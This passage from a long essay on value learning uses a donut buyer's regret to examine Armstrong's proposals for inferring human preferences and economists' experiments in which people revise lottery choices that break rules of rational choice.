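Hearing the buyer repeat the remark to friends would hardly help. Each repetition makes it less likely that the buyer simply loves donuts, but a health seeker and an image-conscious donut lover talk in exactly the same way, so the probability that the buyer is a health seeker never rises above one half.

A private report could separate them. Suppose the buyer also keeps an anonymous food diary, and image-conscious donut lovers stop pretending there, writing "I wish I hadn't" only as often as plain donut lovers do.

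| The buyer's goal | Chance of telling friends | Chance of writing it privately | Probability after telling friends | Probability after doing both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.73 |
| Donuts | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Donuts, while looking healthy | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.44 | 0.21 |

If the diary contains no such remark, the probability of health falls to 0.23, so the diary is informative either way.

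This calculation assumes that the buyer believes the diary is private and that, for each type of person, what they tell their friends doesn't affect what they write. Its most important assumption is that image-conscious people stop performing when nobody is watching. If Byrnes is right that we seek the approval of an imagined audience, many of them will keep performing. If their chance of writing "I wish I hadn't" is 0.5 instead of 0.2, the probability of health after both reports is only 0.56, and if their chance is 0.7, that probability falls back below one half.

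We also can't measure the probabilities of 0.7 and 0.2 without a group of people whose goal we already know to be health, and we can't identify that group by watching people buy donuts. An observer who swapped the two numbers in the first calculation would put the probability of health at 0.22, and no purchase or remark would prove them wrong. One reader of Armstrong's essay gave a simpler case where this approach fails, that of someone with a "hyperregret disorder" who regrets every choice. This person is equally likely to say "I wish I hadn't" whatever their goal, so the remark doesn't change the odds.

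Armstrong concludes from this that normative assumptions are part of the definition of a person's reward function, rather than a means of finding one that already exists. Choosing 0.7 over 0.2 would then be partly a decision about what to call the buyer's goal. Another reader objected that this assumes there are no independent facts about value. Someone who accepts the evidential claim, that the buyer has goals whatever anyone assumes about them, can use the same arithmetic but hold that the likelihoods are right or wrong, even if behavior can't show which.

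### Who decides which statements are lies

A machine might learn to discount insincere statements if we collected many statements people make about their values, asked people to mark the lies and half-truths, and trained a model on the labels. Armstrong objects that this is just asking humans again, at a meta level. If we can't trust someone who says "I am not racist," we have no better reason to trust them when they add "I was telling the truth just now." If other people do the labeling, we judge one group's statements by another group's biases. For example, a friend who thinks all dieting is vanity would mark the donut buyer's regret as fake, while a friend on a diet would mark it as sincere.

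In the Bayesian version, each label is another report with its own likelihoods, so someone has to specify how often a friend calls sincere regret fake. Armstrong suggested asking people such meta-questions in his first essay on regret, and he thinks the answers have some value. But he asks whether we would be comfortable *defining* human values by collecting statements, collecting judgments of those statements and training on both. He expects this procedure to go badly wrong in unusual cases.

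His alternative begins with how people decide that something is a bias. In the anchoring effect, people who have just heard a low, irrelevant number offer less for a product than people who have heard a high one. Hardly anyone thinks that people really want to pay prices close to random numbers. Armstrong compares this with a seller who insults some buyers and compliments others, which leads the complimented buyers to offer more, and with the same exchange broadcast to the world. Even if prices moved by the same amount in all three cases, he would call the effect of the random number a bias, the effect of the public insult perfectly rational, and the effect of the private insult something in between. He thinks we judge this way because pride and shame matter in the stories we tell about ourselves, and random numbers don't.

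He therefore proposes that people first identify the main emotions and narratives they care about and train the AI system to recognize them. Only then would the system interpret people's answers and infer which are reliable. He concedes that this still amounts to learning from human labels, and that other people and cultures would tell different stories. For example, people in a culture that treats temptation as a test of character would see the donut buyer's craving as an obstacle, while people in a culture that treats food as one of the main pleasures of life would see the guilt as the obstacle.

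In *Using lying to detect human values* (2018), Armstrong suggests a method that doesn't require labelling statements about values as true or false. A system is trained to detect lies about ordinary facts, where we can check who was lying, and is then run on statements about values. He argues that people have a model of their own values that feels to them like a set of facts, so lying about values should produce the same grimaces and hesitations as lying about anything else. The method's normative assumption is that the two kinds of lying are alike in this way. This is a more modest assumption than that regret is accurate, because it lets the observer reject some statements.

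The detector would catch an image-conscious donut buyer who knows they are pretending, but it would miss one who has come to believe the pretense. One reader of the essay said that most people they had seen claim values they plainly lacked, such as kindness or a love of animals, sincerely thought they had them. Another reader thought that "I value animals" was nearly worthless as evidence anyway, and that "I value animals more than economic growth" would be more useful. Likewise, we learn less from "I care about my health" than from "I'd give up donuts to lose ten pounds," because only the second includes a trade-off.

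### Should the higher wish always win?

Even if we knew the buyer sincerely wished not to want donuts, we would still have to decide what to do with that wish. Armstrong's answer changed over three years.

Armstrong's *Learning (meta-)preferences* (2016) responds to cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which models the person as knowing their true reward function and trying to maximize it. Since people don't fully know their own, a system built this way could just as well infer the donut buyer's true reward function from the purchases as from the complaints. Armstrong's model starts with the person's revealed preferences and adds a term that corrects for bias. The person's higher-order preferences completely determine the correction, so something counts as a bias only if the person would, at some level, agree that it is one.

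The model includes two kinds of meta-preference. People may disown a factor that influences them, such as prejudice or worry, or they may want their decisions to have a property they lack, such as consistency from one day to the next. The donut buyer who says "I wish I didn't even want them" disowns the craving, so the correction removes it.

A person sometimes has good reason to overrule a meta-preference too. Armstrong retells a story about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, who was offered apple or blueberry pie and ordered apple. When the waitress said there was also cherry, he replied that in that case he would have the blueberry. The joke works because an option that someone doesn't take shouldn't change their choice between the other two, and many people would want their decisions to follow that rule.

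But a polite guest may take the second-largest piece of cake so as not to look greedy. Offered a large, a medium and a small piece, the guest takes the medium one. If someone else has already taken the large piece, the guest takes the small one. A piece the guest was never going to eat has changed their choice between the other two, just as the cherry pie did for Morgenbesser. The guest can be content with this, and so may hold a third-order preference for good manners over the consistency rule. Armstrong allows only one further level.

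In this model, higher levels always take precedence over lower ones. Armstrong recognized that this was crude. People want to procrastinate less, he wrote, but not if they would lose too much imagination. He didn't know how to weigh the two, so he let a still higher preference for imagination override part of the wish to procrastinate less.

For the donut buyer, the rule means that health takes priority every evening, however weak the wish and however great the pleasure. This can also make the buyer miserable, because a helper that followed the 2016 rule would delete the craving from its model of what the buyer wants and then withhold the donut. The buyer would still crave a donut but not get one, which is the worst of the four outcomes in the example based on Jeffrey's theory.

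Armstrong's 2019 research agenda for turning one person's preferences into a single utility function no longer gives meta-preferences strict precedence over other preferences. Every preference has a weight that reflects how strongly the person holds it, and meta-preferences raise or lower the weights of the preferences they apply to, so a vague wish to meet some standard of behavior does not automatically override a strong love for a particular person.

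Suppose the donut buyer's preference for the donut has a weight of 5 and their preference for health a weight of 3. Without any meta-preference, the donut ranks first. If the wish not to want donuts halves the donut's weight to 2.5, health ranks first. If the wish is weaker and multiplies the weight by 0.8, the weight falls only to 4 and the donut still ranks first. The ranking reverses when the multiplier drops below 0.6. Under the 2016 rule, either wish would have been enough to rank health first.

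This seems closer to how we treat our friends. We would hide the donuts from a friend who has begged us to for months, but still pass the plate to one who sighs that they really shouldn't. However, the observer must now measure how strong the craving, the preference for health and the wish each are, whereas the older rule needed only their order.

An intermediate version, *Resolving human values, completely and adequately* (2018), considers a dilemma much like the buyer's, between eating bacon and staying slim. The AI system estimates how strongly a person holds each value and how far each value endorses or disowns the others. Armstrong distinguishes disowning a preference from holding the opposite one. Someone who says "I'm not worried about my weight" is disowning the wish to be slim, but they don't want to be fat. He therefore lets disapproval reduce the weight given to a preference to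 zero, but not below. By the same reasoning, a donut buyer who disowns the craving hasn't acquired a goal of avoiding donuts, and wouldn't want a helper to cross the street to avoid them.

The 2018 version also uses forecasts of how the person's values will change. The system may predict that someone who sees themselves as disciplined will find losing weight unpleasant, give up, and come to see themselves as someone who accepts their flaws. It would then treat slimness as less important to them today. This is meant to correct people's mistakes about what they want, and sometimes it would. But it is hard to tell from the forecast whether the person will have learned that slimness never mattered to them or will have been worn down by the craving. If the donut buyer is going to stop resisting, the system would count that as evidence about their goals now.

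### What the weights measure

Weights of 5 and 3 can't be meaningfully compared until both preferences are on a common scale. In *Synthesising divergent preferences* (2019), Armstrong tends toward a rule that scales each preference so that the gap between the worst and best outcomes the person could bring about is 1. Suppose the donut preference runs from no donuts this year to one every evening, so that tonight's donut is worth 1/365 of the range. The health preference runs from the worst health the buyer could bring about to the best, and tonight's donut might reduce health by 1/2,000 of that range. Multiplying by the weights of 5 and 3 gives about 0.014 for eating the donut and 0.0015 for skipping it. Eating it would still score higher if a meta-preference had halved the donut preference's weight. Someone who wanted the opposite result could get it by choosing a different range.

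A reader of the essay objected that the rule makes a person's values depend on how much they can do. Two people who feel the same about health and donuts would get different results if one had more power over their own health. Armstrong accepted this dependence and said that no other rule he knew of did better. He also admitted that the result depends on when one applies the rule, so one has to apply it once and keep the result. The reader took this as a sign that something was wrong with the idea.

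Adding up weighted preferences has another risk. A second reader imagined a thousand weak preferences, each meant to range between 0 and 1, one of which has an unnoticed error that lets it reach a million. The system would pursue that one and neglect the rest. Armstrong agreed and said he would rather use a formula that prioritizes whichever preference is least satisfied. He still opposed discarding weak preferences. He argued that a preference with a tiny weight rarely changes a decision, while most imagined AI catastrophes involve a system whose goals are too simple. So the buyer's fondness for donuts would still be counted even if they renounced it completely.

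In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) reject a premise that all of these versions share, that preferences adequately represent human values. They also challenge the view that being rational means satisfying one's preferences as far as possible. The donut buyer's case gives their challenge some support. A weight of 3 records how much health counts for the buyer, but not why. A good helper would treat a wish to live to see one's children grow up differently from a wish to fit into last year's trousers, even if both gave health the same weight.

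### Questions the person has never considered

At any given moment, people aren't thinking about most of their preferences. Someone choosing a donut isn't thinking about their views on inheritance tax, though they could describe them if asked. In *One-step hypothetical preferences*, Armstrong tries to define the preferences that a short prompt would bring out.

He imagines every event that could make a person think about a situation and judge some part of it better or worse, such as a friend's question, an email or something on television. The judgment counts even if the person doesn't say it aloud. Each event must be short and the first of its kind within a limited period, such as a week. These conditions keep the person close to their ordinary state and give the AI system little chance to shape the answer. Nobody could put all these prompts to one person, so the system would have to estimate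 how the person would react to each.

The prompts can raise problems the person has never faced, such as Armstrong's example of whether a newly discovered tribe of Neanderthals should have human rights. He calls such questions "one-step" hypotheticals because the person reacts to something new without first becoming someone else. He contrasts them with coherent extrapolated volition, an older proposal that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster.

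A useful question for the donut buyer might be, "If the shop closed down tomorrow, would you be relieved?" They have probably never thought about it, so they have no answer rehearsed for their friends. But they might also say yes to an equally short question, "Would you miss it?" The 2018 essay gives a similar example with liposuction. The same people might oppose it if the description began "lazy people can cheat by" and favor it if the description began "efficient people can optimise by." Armstrong expects contradictions like these and thinks their pattern is informative. We learn more from a buyer who would both be relieved and miss the shop than from one who only wishes they hadn't eaten the donut.

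When a reader asked whether the questions reveal hidden preferences or force people to invent them, Armstrong answered that they do a bit of both. This is a problem for anyone trying to find a goal that already existed, because the method doesn't distinguish answers that are evidence of what the buyer wants from answers that create it.

It is also unclear why the earliest reaction should be the best one. Armstrong (2019), in *A small example of one-step hypotheticals*, says that one or two questions about a violin would change a person's attitude to it and taint any further answers. A commenter asked whether the original answers might be the tainted ones, since people have usually thought longer by the time they give the later ones. A first reaction may only repeat what a person's upbringing taught them, as with Huckleberry Finn. But if we let them think for longer, someone must choose which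 arguments they hear.

Armstrong discusses this choice in *Models of preferences in distant situations* (2019). To learn what someone would prefer in a very unfamiliar situation, a system could estimate what they would want after getting there. That preference is many steps removed from the present, and the system could influence it by choosing the route. Or the system could apply the person's current preferences and meta-preferences to the new situation. Those preferences may be wrong there, and the person may end up railing against them. The donut buyer could face a small version of this problem if they let an app block payments to the shop for a year and then moved to a town where the shop was the only place to meet people.

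### Wishes about wishes about wishes

Weights are easy to adjust as long as each meta-preference concerns only the preferences below it, but people's meta-preferences aren't so orderly. For example, a wish for simple values is itself simple, so it could end up strengthening itself. A wish for complex values is also simple, so it could undermine itself.

The 2018 essay has a mechanical solution for values that refer to one another in a circle. The procedure puts the values in some order and goes through them one at a time, adjusting each value's weight only by the approval or disapproval of values earlier in the order, and never letting a weight fall below zero. It repeats this for every possible order and averages the results.

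Suppose the donut buyer values self-control with a weight of 3 and spontaneity with a weight of 2, and that each value reduces the other by half of its own current weight. If self-control comes first, it keeps its 3, and spontaneity falls to 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. If spontaneity comes first, it keeps its 2, and self-control falls to 3 − 1 = 2. Averaging over the two orders gives 2.5 for self-control and 1.25 for spontaneity. Both weights stay positive, and self-control now has twice the weight of spontaneity, up from one and a half times. Armstrong says there is no real insight in this procedure. It guarantees an answer, but nothing about the buyer makes averaging over orders the right way to settle the conflict.

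Armstrong has no solution to a more ordinary kind of self-reference, which he calls "You're not the boss of me!" Many people, if a machine told them what they really wanted, would insist on principle that they wanted something else, so they would have a preference against any list of goals the system produced. Armstrong suggests that if they would object equally to any answer, the system may as well ignore the objection. If they would object more to some answers than to others, it could look for one they mind less. The donut buyer might accept "you want to be healthy" from a doctor, but resent it from a phone and buy two donuts in protest, which would express a goal other than eating donuts.

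### Looking inside the head

All these methods need a definition of the preferences they are meant to detect. In later work, Armstrong defines them as judgments inside a person's mental models. When someone imagines a real or hypothetical situation, they may label one outcome, action or possibility as better or worse than another. Preferences are built from these labels, and reports, choices and perhaps brain scans are evidence of what the labels are. He sees a practical advantage in starting with this definition, because we can use it to predict when each method will fail. For instance, reports are unreliable when a person is likely to be lying, because what they say may differ from the judgment they hold.

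A critic discussing this work objected that inner preferences are no easier to identify than ordinary ones, and that the impossibility result applies to them unchanged. Armstrong replied that the result concerns only what an agent does. Two programs with the same output can differ internally, and an observer who reads the code can use that difference.

*Figuring out what Alice wants, part II* illustrates this with a game of poker. Alice holds a good hand, but Bob is playing confidently, and one combination of cards would let him beat her. She may want to win his money or to lose to him and get into his good graces. Her program estimates her chance of winning from the cards, Bob's behavior or a mixture of the two. In one version, she wants to win, expects to because of her cards, and calls whenever the estimate is above 0.5. In another, she wants to lose, expects to because of Bob's confidence,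 and calls whenever the estimate is below 0.5. She calls this hand in both versions, but anyone who could read the program could tell them apart by the direction of the inequality.

At least, they would if they knew what the numbers meant. Armstrong admits that he helped the reader by giving parts of the program suggestive names. The number produced by the part that responds to Bob's manner might be an estimate of how strong his cards are. But if Alice thinks Bob is a skilled bluffer, the same number would mean that his cards are weak, and a version that seemed to be folding to avoid a loss would be folding in order to lose. Armstrong would look at how the number changes with experience. If it moves in the right direction each time Bob reveals his cards, we have some reason to call it an estimate of his hand.

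Even that test can mislead. In a word-guessing game, Alice's partner gives the clue "Aquatic" for "Dolphin," and she chooses "New York." Her model of how he connects words is bad, and it gets worse each round. We could say that she is trying to win and failing, or that she is playing to lose. Armstrong would call this an honest failure only if the faulty model of his word associations were part of a larger model of him that she used whenever she saw him or thought about him.

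*Normative assumptions need not be complex* (2019) argues that an assumption can pick out human goals from the inside without being as complicated as the goals themselves. Its example is a short rule for reading an agent's code. Suppose one component of the code turns histories into numbers and another uses those numbers to choose actions. If the agent's actions come from running the second component on the first, the rule takes the first as the agent's reward function. The rule stays short however large the reward function is. If it finds no such components, it returns a reward of zero, which Armstrong says would happen with a human brain. He hopes for a more elaborate rule that works on humans but hasn't written one.

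The short rule also shows why the critic's objection still has some force. If someone wrote the donut buyer's code in the sign-flipped form, the rule would find a reward function that favors illness and a planner that always acts against it. An agent with that code might really want to be ill, or the code might just be an odd way of writing down a wish for health. Reading all of the code wouldn't tell us which, because we would still need to decide which number inside the agent counts as its goal.

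The critic gave another example, which is closer to real brains. Our mental models of other people include *their* judgments of better and worse, so an observer who finds a judgment in someone's head must also work out whose it is. If the donut buyer thinks of a dieting friend while passing the shop, the thought "donuts are bad" may be part of their model of the friend. An observer who took the thought as the buyer's own would mistake the friend's goal for the buyer's. If Byrnes is right about where endorsement comes from, the friend's judgment may become the buyer's gradually, without a single moment of change.

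## Laboratory experiments in which people revise their own choices

An observer who can't see inside the donut buyer's head could show the buyer the purchases alongside the complaint and ask which of the two they would like to change. Economists have run experiments like this since the 1960s, using lotteries instead of donuts. These experiments test the rule that a choice is a mistake if the person would correct it after seeing that it conflicts with something else they want.

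The statistician Leonard Savage gave the classic example in 1954. He noticed that two of his own choices between gambles broke a rule he had proposed for rational decisions, and after thinking it over he kept the rule and reversed one of the choices. He granted that preferences are subjective and so can't be wrong in the ordinary sense, but he still felt that he had "corrected an error." In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) tested whether other people would do the same with money at stake.

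### Which choices to discard

Anyone who judges people's welfare by their choices needs a way to deal with choices that conflict. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) starts from a cautious criterion, under which a person unambiguously chooses x over y if they never choose y when x is available, whatever the "ancillary condition." An ancillary condition is anything about the situation, other than the options themselves, that may affect the choice but that a planner has no reason to care about, such as when the person chooses or which option is the default.

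Suppose the donut buyer picks an apple when ordering at noon for the evening, but a donut at the shop door. They don't unambiguously choose either over the other, so a planner can't use the criterion to rank the two foods without discarding either the noon choice or the one at the door.

Bernheim and Rangel would mainly discard choices where there is evidence that the person misunderstood the options, perhaps through inattention, faulty memory or a wrong forecast of the consequences. They give the example of American visitors to Britain who look left before stepping into the road and are hit by traffic from the right, though nobody concludes that they wanted to be hit. They count a choice as a mistake if the person misunderstood the options in this way and their other choices contradict it.

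They apply the same reasoning to addiction. Citing neuroscience, they argue that after repeated use of a drug, the cues associated with it disrupt the brain's forecasts of reward. A planner should therefore disregard what addicts choose near those cues and rely on what they choose elsewhere. The smell from the shop door might affect the donut buyer similarly, but that would need evidence.

Bernheim and Rangel object to asking the buyer at noon which of the two choices should count. The answer would be one more choice made at a distance from the donut, so it can't settle whether distance helps or harms a person's judgment. If that answer needs the backing of a further choice, there is no natural place to stop, which is close to Watson's objection to second-order volitions. They also see problems with following the more frequent choice, because the person may see most clearly in the rarer situation.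 By their standard, a revised choice should overrule the original only if the person understood more when they revised it.

In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) call a choice improvable if a planner would choose differently given the same information, full knowledge of what the person cares about and a perfect ability to find the best option. The term is broader than "mistake." For example, a mental shortcut may be improvable without being a mistake, if the effort it saves outweighs the harm from the bad decisions it causes.

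People can make improvable choices because they misunderstand the options, apply the wrong objectives or fail to pick the option that best meets their objectives. Bernheim and colleagues doubt that anyone could prove a person's objectives wrong. If someone drinks a lot of soda, we may be able to show that they don't know the health risks or weren't thinking about them. But if they know all the consequences and still think the soda is worth it, no further fact will show that they are wrong. Someone who knows the consequences of eating a donut, thinks it isn't worth it and buys it anyway must be failing to pick the best option. That failure is harder to detect than a misunderstanding.

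One way to look for such failures is to ask people how confident they are in their choices. Bernheim and colleagues did this in experiments with more than 4,000 people, mostly on choices between lotteries, and found that people often had low confidence for reasons other than thinking they had chosen badly. Some worried about bad luck, and others saw little difference between the options.

### Choosing a rule, breaking it and looking again

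Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment had three parts. In the first, subjects saw eighteen rules for choosing between lotteries. Colored circles stood for the lotteries, which could pay anything from $0 to $30, so subjects had to judge each rule in general. For each rule, they decided whether to let the computer apply it for them or to make the choice themselves. At the end, the experimenters paid them according to one decision drawn at random from the whole session, so they had a reason to take these decisions seriously.

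Six of the rules came from the standard theory of rational choice, and another six were their opposites. Under the opposite of transitivity, for instance, if you choose A over B and B over C, you should get C rather than A. Nobody has much reason to want that, so the opposites served as controls for subjects who would agree to any rule or just wanted to avoid deciding. The last six were meaningless and made the connection between the rules and their opposites harder to spot.

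One of the six standard rules is the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which Sidney Morgenbesser broke when he switched pies. Nielsen and Rehbeck tested it with lotteries such as these, each of which pays nothing if it doesn't pay the prize:

| Lottery | Chance of winning | Prize |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | $6 |
| B | 20% | $10 |
| C | 20% | $7 |

Lottery C is plainly worse than B, so hardly anyone would take it. Under the rule, someone who picks B from all three should also pick B when only A and B are available. Some people instead pick B from the three but A from the pair, perhaps because B looks better next to C.

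In the second part, subjects made 33 lottery choices, most of which the experimenters had adapted from earlier studies to tempt subjects into breaking the rules. In the third part, the computer showed them each conflict between a rule they had selected and their lottery choices. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or change nothing, and the revised choices could also determine their pay. Nielsen and Rehbeck assume that these later choices are closer to what subjects want because subjects now have strictly more information, which is the kind of reason Bernheim and Rangel ask for.

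The main results come from 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University. Between 82% and 90% of them selected each standard rule, and about 11% selected each opposite rule. But people who selected a rule were no better at following it. They broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who hadn't selected it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Nielsen and Rehbeck's subjects who had selected a standard rule broke it 468 times in all. The table shows how they dealt with these conflicts. It leaves out a few cases in which they changed both the rule and their lottery choices, or changed their choices in a way that still broke the rule.

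| Rule | Selected the rule | Changed the lotteries | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency: make the same choice whenever the same pair comes up | 85% | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Irrelevant alternatives: an option you don't take should not affect your choice | 83% | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity: if you choose A over B and B over C, choose A over C | 83% | 66% | 5% | 17% |
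| Branch independence: changing a part that both lotteries share should not affect your choice | 82% | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Independence: mixing the same third lottery into both options should not affect your choice | 83% | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Dominance: take the lottery that is more likely to beat any given amount | 90% | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| All six standard rules | about 85% | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| The six opposites | about 11% | 20% | 35% | 33% |

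When subjects resolved a conflict between their lottery choices and a rule they had selected by changing only one of the two, they kept the rule 79% of the time if it was a standard rule and 36% of the time if it was an opposite rule. With lotteries A, B and C, 18 people had selected the rule but broken it in their choices. Nielsen and Rehbeck report that 15 of them changed their lottery choices, three left the conflict unresolved, and nobody dropped the rule.

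Subjects could also decide that the endorsement was the mistake, and they did so in 13% of conflicts. Bethel's Porsche lover would need that option too, because it might be better for him or her to give up the wish not to want the car. A donut experiment that only let people cancel their purchases would be biased toward health.

People may have left some conflicts unresolved because they were tired. In a second version of the experiment, where it cost a dollar to choose for oneself, subjects left 33% of conflicts unresolved at their first opportunity for a given rule and 65% at their last. But 46% of subjects valued the chance to revise their choices under at least one rule enough to give up a dollar for it.

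### Revising because someone asked

People may change an answer merely because an experimenter asks about it, which is a form of demand effect. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, measured part of this effect. They asked 596 Cornell students to make imaginary retirement investments and presented essentially the same choice in several ways. For example, one screen might show a gamble in two stages, and another might show the same gamble with the probabilities already multiplied together. Students then saw pairs of their choices side by side, said whether it made sense to choose the same way in both, and could change one, both or neither.

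About half of these pairs were placebos, in which the two choices already agreed. The 237 students who came back for a second session a few weeks later revised 46.0% of the conflicting pairs but only 1.9% of the placebos, so being asked to reconsider had little effect by itself. The placebos can't rule out that students felt pressure to look consistent, because that pressure arises only when choices conflict.

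By the end of the second session, the students' inconsistencies had fallen from 22.4% to 8.4% of the possible cases. Circular choices, where someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, fell from 38.1% of the possible cases to 5.3%. Benjamin and colleagues also estimated that the random variation in the students' choices fell by about 70%. They found no sign that the students had become systematically bolder or more cautious, although that estimate is imprecise.

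Repeated reconsideration did not reduce one kind of inconsistency in students' choices. According to expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk, an investor at a decision point should choose the same way whether or not they can see what else could have happened. Some students chose differently when the screen showed them this. Perhaps a person with $72,000 feels differently about a gamble if they know they could have had $150,000, and does not consider that feeling an error.

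### People who stand by their violations

The independence rule has the longest history of resistance. Nielsen and Rehbeck tested it with two choices adapted from Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Subjects chose between $10 for certain and an 80% chance of $13.50, and also between a 25% chance of $10 and a 20% chance of $13.50. The second choice is the first with every chance of winning cut to a quarter:

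100% × ¼ = 25%

80% × ¼ = 20%

Under the rule, anyone who takes the certain $10 should also take the 25% chance of $10. Many people take the certain $10 but then choose the chance of $13.50. They can explain that they value certainty, which neither option in the second choice offers.

In *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974), Paul Slovic and Tversky gave subjects written arguments for and against their choices in problems of this type. Few changed their minds. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues point out in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) that the study had only 29 subjects and used hypothetical choices. Steven Humphrey and Nadia-Yasmine Kruse ran larger studies to modern experimental standards in 2024 and 2025. They also found that people often kept choices that broke the rule after reading arguments against them.

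Nielsen and Rehbeck's results for the two choices above support the same conclusion. Of the 37 people who had selected the independence rule and then broken it in these choices, 21 left the conflict unresolved, 11 changed their lottery choices to fit the rule, and four dropped the rule.

Herweg and colleagues modified Nielsen and Rehbeck's design to make it easier for people to defend a violation. They left out the opposite rules, since even a doubtful rule may look sensible next to an absurd one. They called each rule a "choice assistant" and showed people all the choices related to a rule together, including those that already followed it. They also displayed the lotteries in a way that made it easy to see what one would miss by choosing each. Here is one pair from their experiment, in which each column has its own probability:

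| | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First lottery | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Second lottery | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries have a 20% chance of paying €30, but the first has a 42% chance of paying €9 and the second only 38%. The dominance rule therefore favors the first. But someone who takes the first lottery and lands in the last column gets nothing and knows the second would have paid €30. A person who dreads that experience might take the second lottery and see no error in doing so. We can't tell from the choice alone whether the dread is part of the person's goals or a bias in their planner.

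Herweg and colleagues recorded how each of 237 subjects in Bonn dealt with four of the rules. They counted a violation as a mistake if the person in the end endorsed the rule and changed their lottery choices to fit it, and as intentional if the person in the end rejected the rule and still broke it. About 70% of the violations that met one of these definitions were intentional. Just under half of the subjects fell into a clear category overall. Of these, 24% never broke a rule, 24% broke rules only by mistake and 52% broke them only intentionally.

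This method has a bias, because it would count someone who never endorsed a rule and was too tired to revise anything as an intentional violator. Herweg and colleagues checked for this and found that people had changed their minds about the rule in 29% of the intentional cases, compared with 3% of the mistakes, so at least some of the intentional violators were paying attention in the last part.

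### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from which people the researchers count. Nielsen and Rehbeck offered a revision only to people who had selected a rule and then broken it. When Herweg and colleagues limited their data to people who had endorsed the rule at the start, the share of violations that were intentional fell from 73% to 43% for transitivity, from 91% to 63% for branch independence, and from 45% to 13% for dominance. Dominance was the only rule for which mistakes were then clearly more common than intentional violations.

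Which group to count depends on the question. A study of whether people correct lapses from their own standards can reasonably start with those who hold the standard, since a donut buyer who never claimed to care about health has no lapse to correct. But studying only that group can't show how many people hold the standard, or whether economists are right to impose it on everyone.

How the rules are presented seems to affect how many people endorse them. Endorsement averaged 61% in Bonn, against about 85% in Ohio, and for branch independence 40% against 82%. Herweg and colleagues suspect that the absurd rules had made the standard ones look good, but they also changed the wording and the diagrams, so we can't tell which change was responsible. How the lotteries were displayed mattered less than they had expected. When another 112 subjects saw the lotteries in Nielsen and Rehbeck's format,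 nobody broke the dominance rule, but most of the clear violations of the other three rules were still intentional.

Demand effects are hard to exclude, especially online. Nielsen and Rehbeck repeated their experiment on the internet with 500 people, testing only the independence rule. Subjects who had selected the rule changed their lottery choices to fit it in 31% of conflicts, and those who had selected its opposite changed theirs to fit the opposite equally often. In that sample, then, revising choices to fit a rule was poor evidence of considered support for it. People with below-average scores on a test of reflective thinking were about twice as likely to follow the independence rule as to drop it, while those with above-average scores were about equally likely to do either. Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest that the low scorers might prefer the rule more strongly, but these subjects might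 also be more willing to defer to whatever rule is on the screen.

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalyzed the original data rule by rule, giving each person equal weight. The average had hidden large differences between rules, partly because dominance accounted for 194 of the 468 conflicts. They found that transitivity and irrelevant alternatives were the only rules for which people changed their lottery choices to fit the standard rule more often than to fit its opposite. The comparison is weak for some of the other rules. For instance, people corrected 79% of their violations of consistency, but there were only seven violations of its opposite to compare them with.

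The French team then ran a new online experiment on irrelevant alternatives with 451 Americans. Among people who had selected the rule and broken it, the average person corrected 21% of their violations, compared with 7% for the opposite rule. In the original laboratory experiment, the same figures were 71% and 17%. The effect is real but much smaller online. The online subjects may not have been reading closely, since 78% selected the rule and 51% selected its opposite, which means at least 29% selected both.

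Bayle and colleagues suggest that people may leave some violations uncorrected because they reject the rule, or because the rule is so complicated that they can't see how they have broken it. Only the people who reject the rule have decided to keep the violation, because the others don't see the conflict.

For dominance, confusion is more likely. It was the most popular rule and the one that people corrected least. One of Nielsen and Rehbeck's questions offered these two lotteries:

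| Lottery | Lowest prize | Middle prize | Top prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 21% chance of $1 | 18% chance of $10.25 | 61% chance of $11 |
| B | 1% chance of $1 | 19% chance of $2 | 80% chance of $11 |

Lottery B is better, with an 80% chance of at least $10.25 against 79% for A, and a much smaller chance of getting $1. But anyone who compares the prizes column by column sees two ties and a large advantage for A. Of the 48 people who had selected the dominance rule and then chose A, 26 kept both the rule and their choice, and only 10 changed their lotteries. It seems unlikely that so many people wanted the worse lottery.

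For independence, there is more reason to think that people disagree with the rule. Bernheim and colleagues asked subjects to write down the odds and prizes of each lottery before choosing. Subjects who did so correctly still took the safer option 15 percentage points more often in undiluted choices, like the one with the certain $10, than in diluted ones. Among those who made errors, the gap was only 8 points. Misreading the lotteries therefore doesn't seem to explain the pattern, although the researchers also found that this check misses many errors in problems where one answer is plainly right.

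### From lotteries to cravings

The donut buyer is like a subject who selected a rule and then broke it. In these experiments, people who selected rules they had a financial reason to want broke them just as often as people who hadn't selected them, even though no craving was involved. The nightly purchases therefore don't prove that the buyer's wish for health is insincere.

In other respects, the comparison is poor. Subjects who correct a lottery choice have usually learned that two of their choices conflict, whereas the donut buyer already knows this and complains about it. Showing the buyer a list of their purchases might help if they had lost count, but would otherwise add little.

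Subjects also revised their lottery choices in the same calm laboratory where they had first made them. If we asked the donut buyer to revise at noon and again at the shop door, we might get two different answers, and we would still face Bernheim and Rangel's question of which situation to trust. Moreover, a craving pushes in one direction, so people correcting impulses should revise their choices in a consistent direction, such as toward fewer donuts. Benjamin and colleagues found less random variation in the revised choices but no clear shift toward caution or boldness, which looks more like people correcting slips than impulses.

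Changing a lottery choice on a screen also requires little sacrifice. The donut buyer has to give up tonight's donut, and saying at noon that they would is easy. A stronger test is whether they would accept a real restriction on what they can buy later, as people do when they sign commitment contracts.

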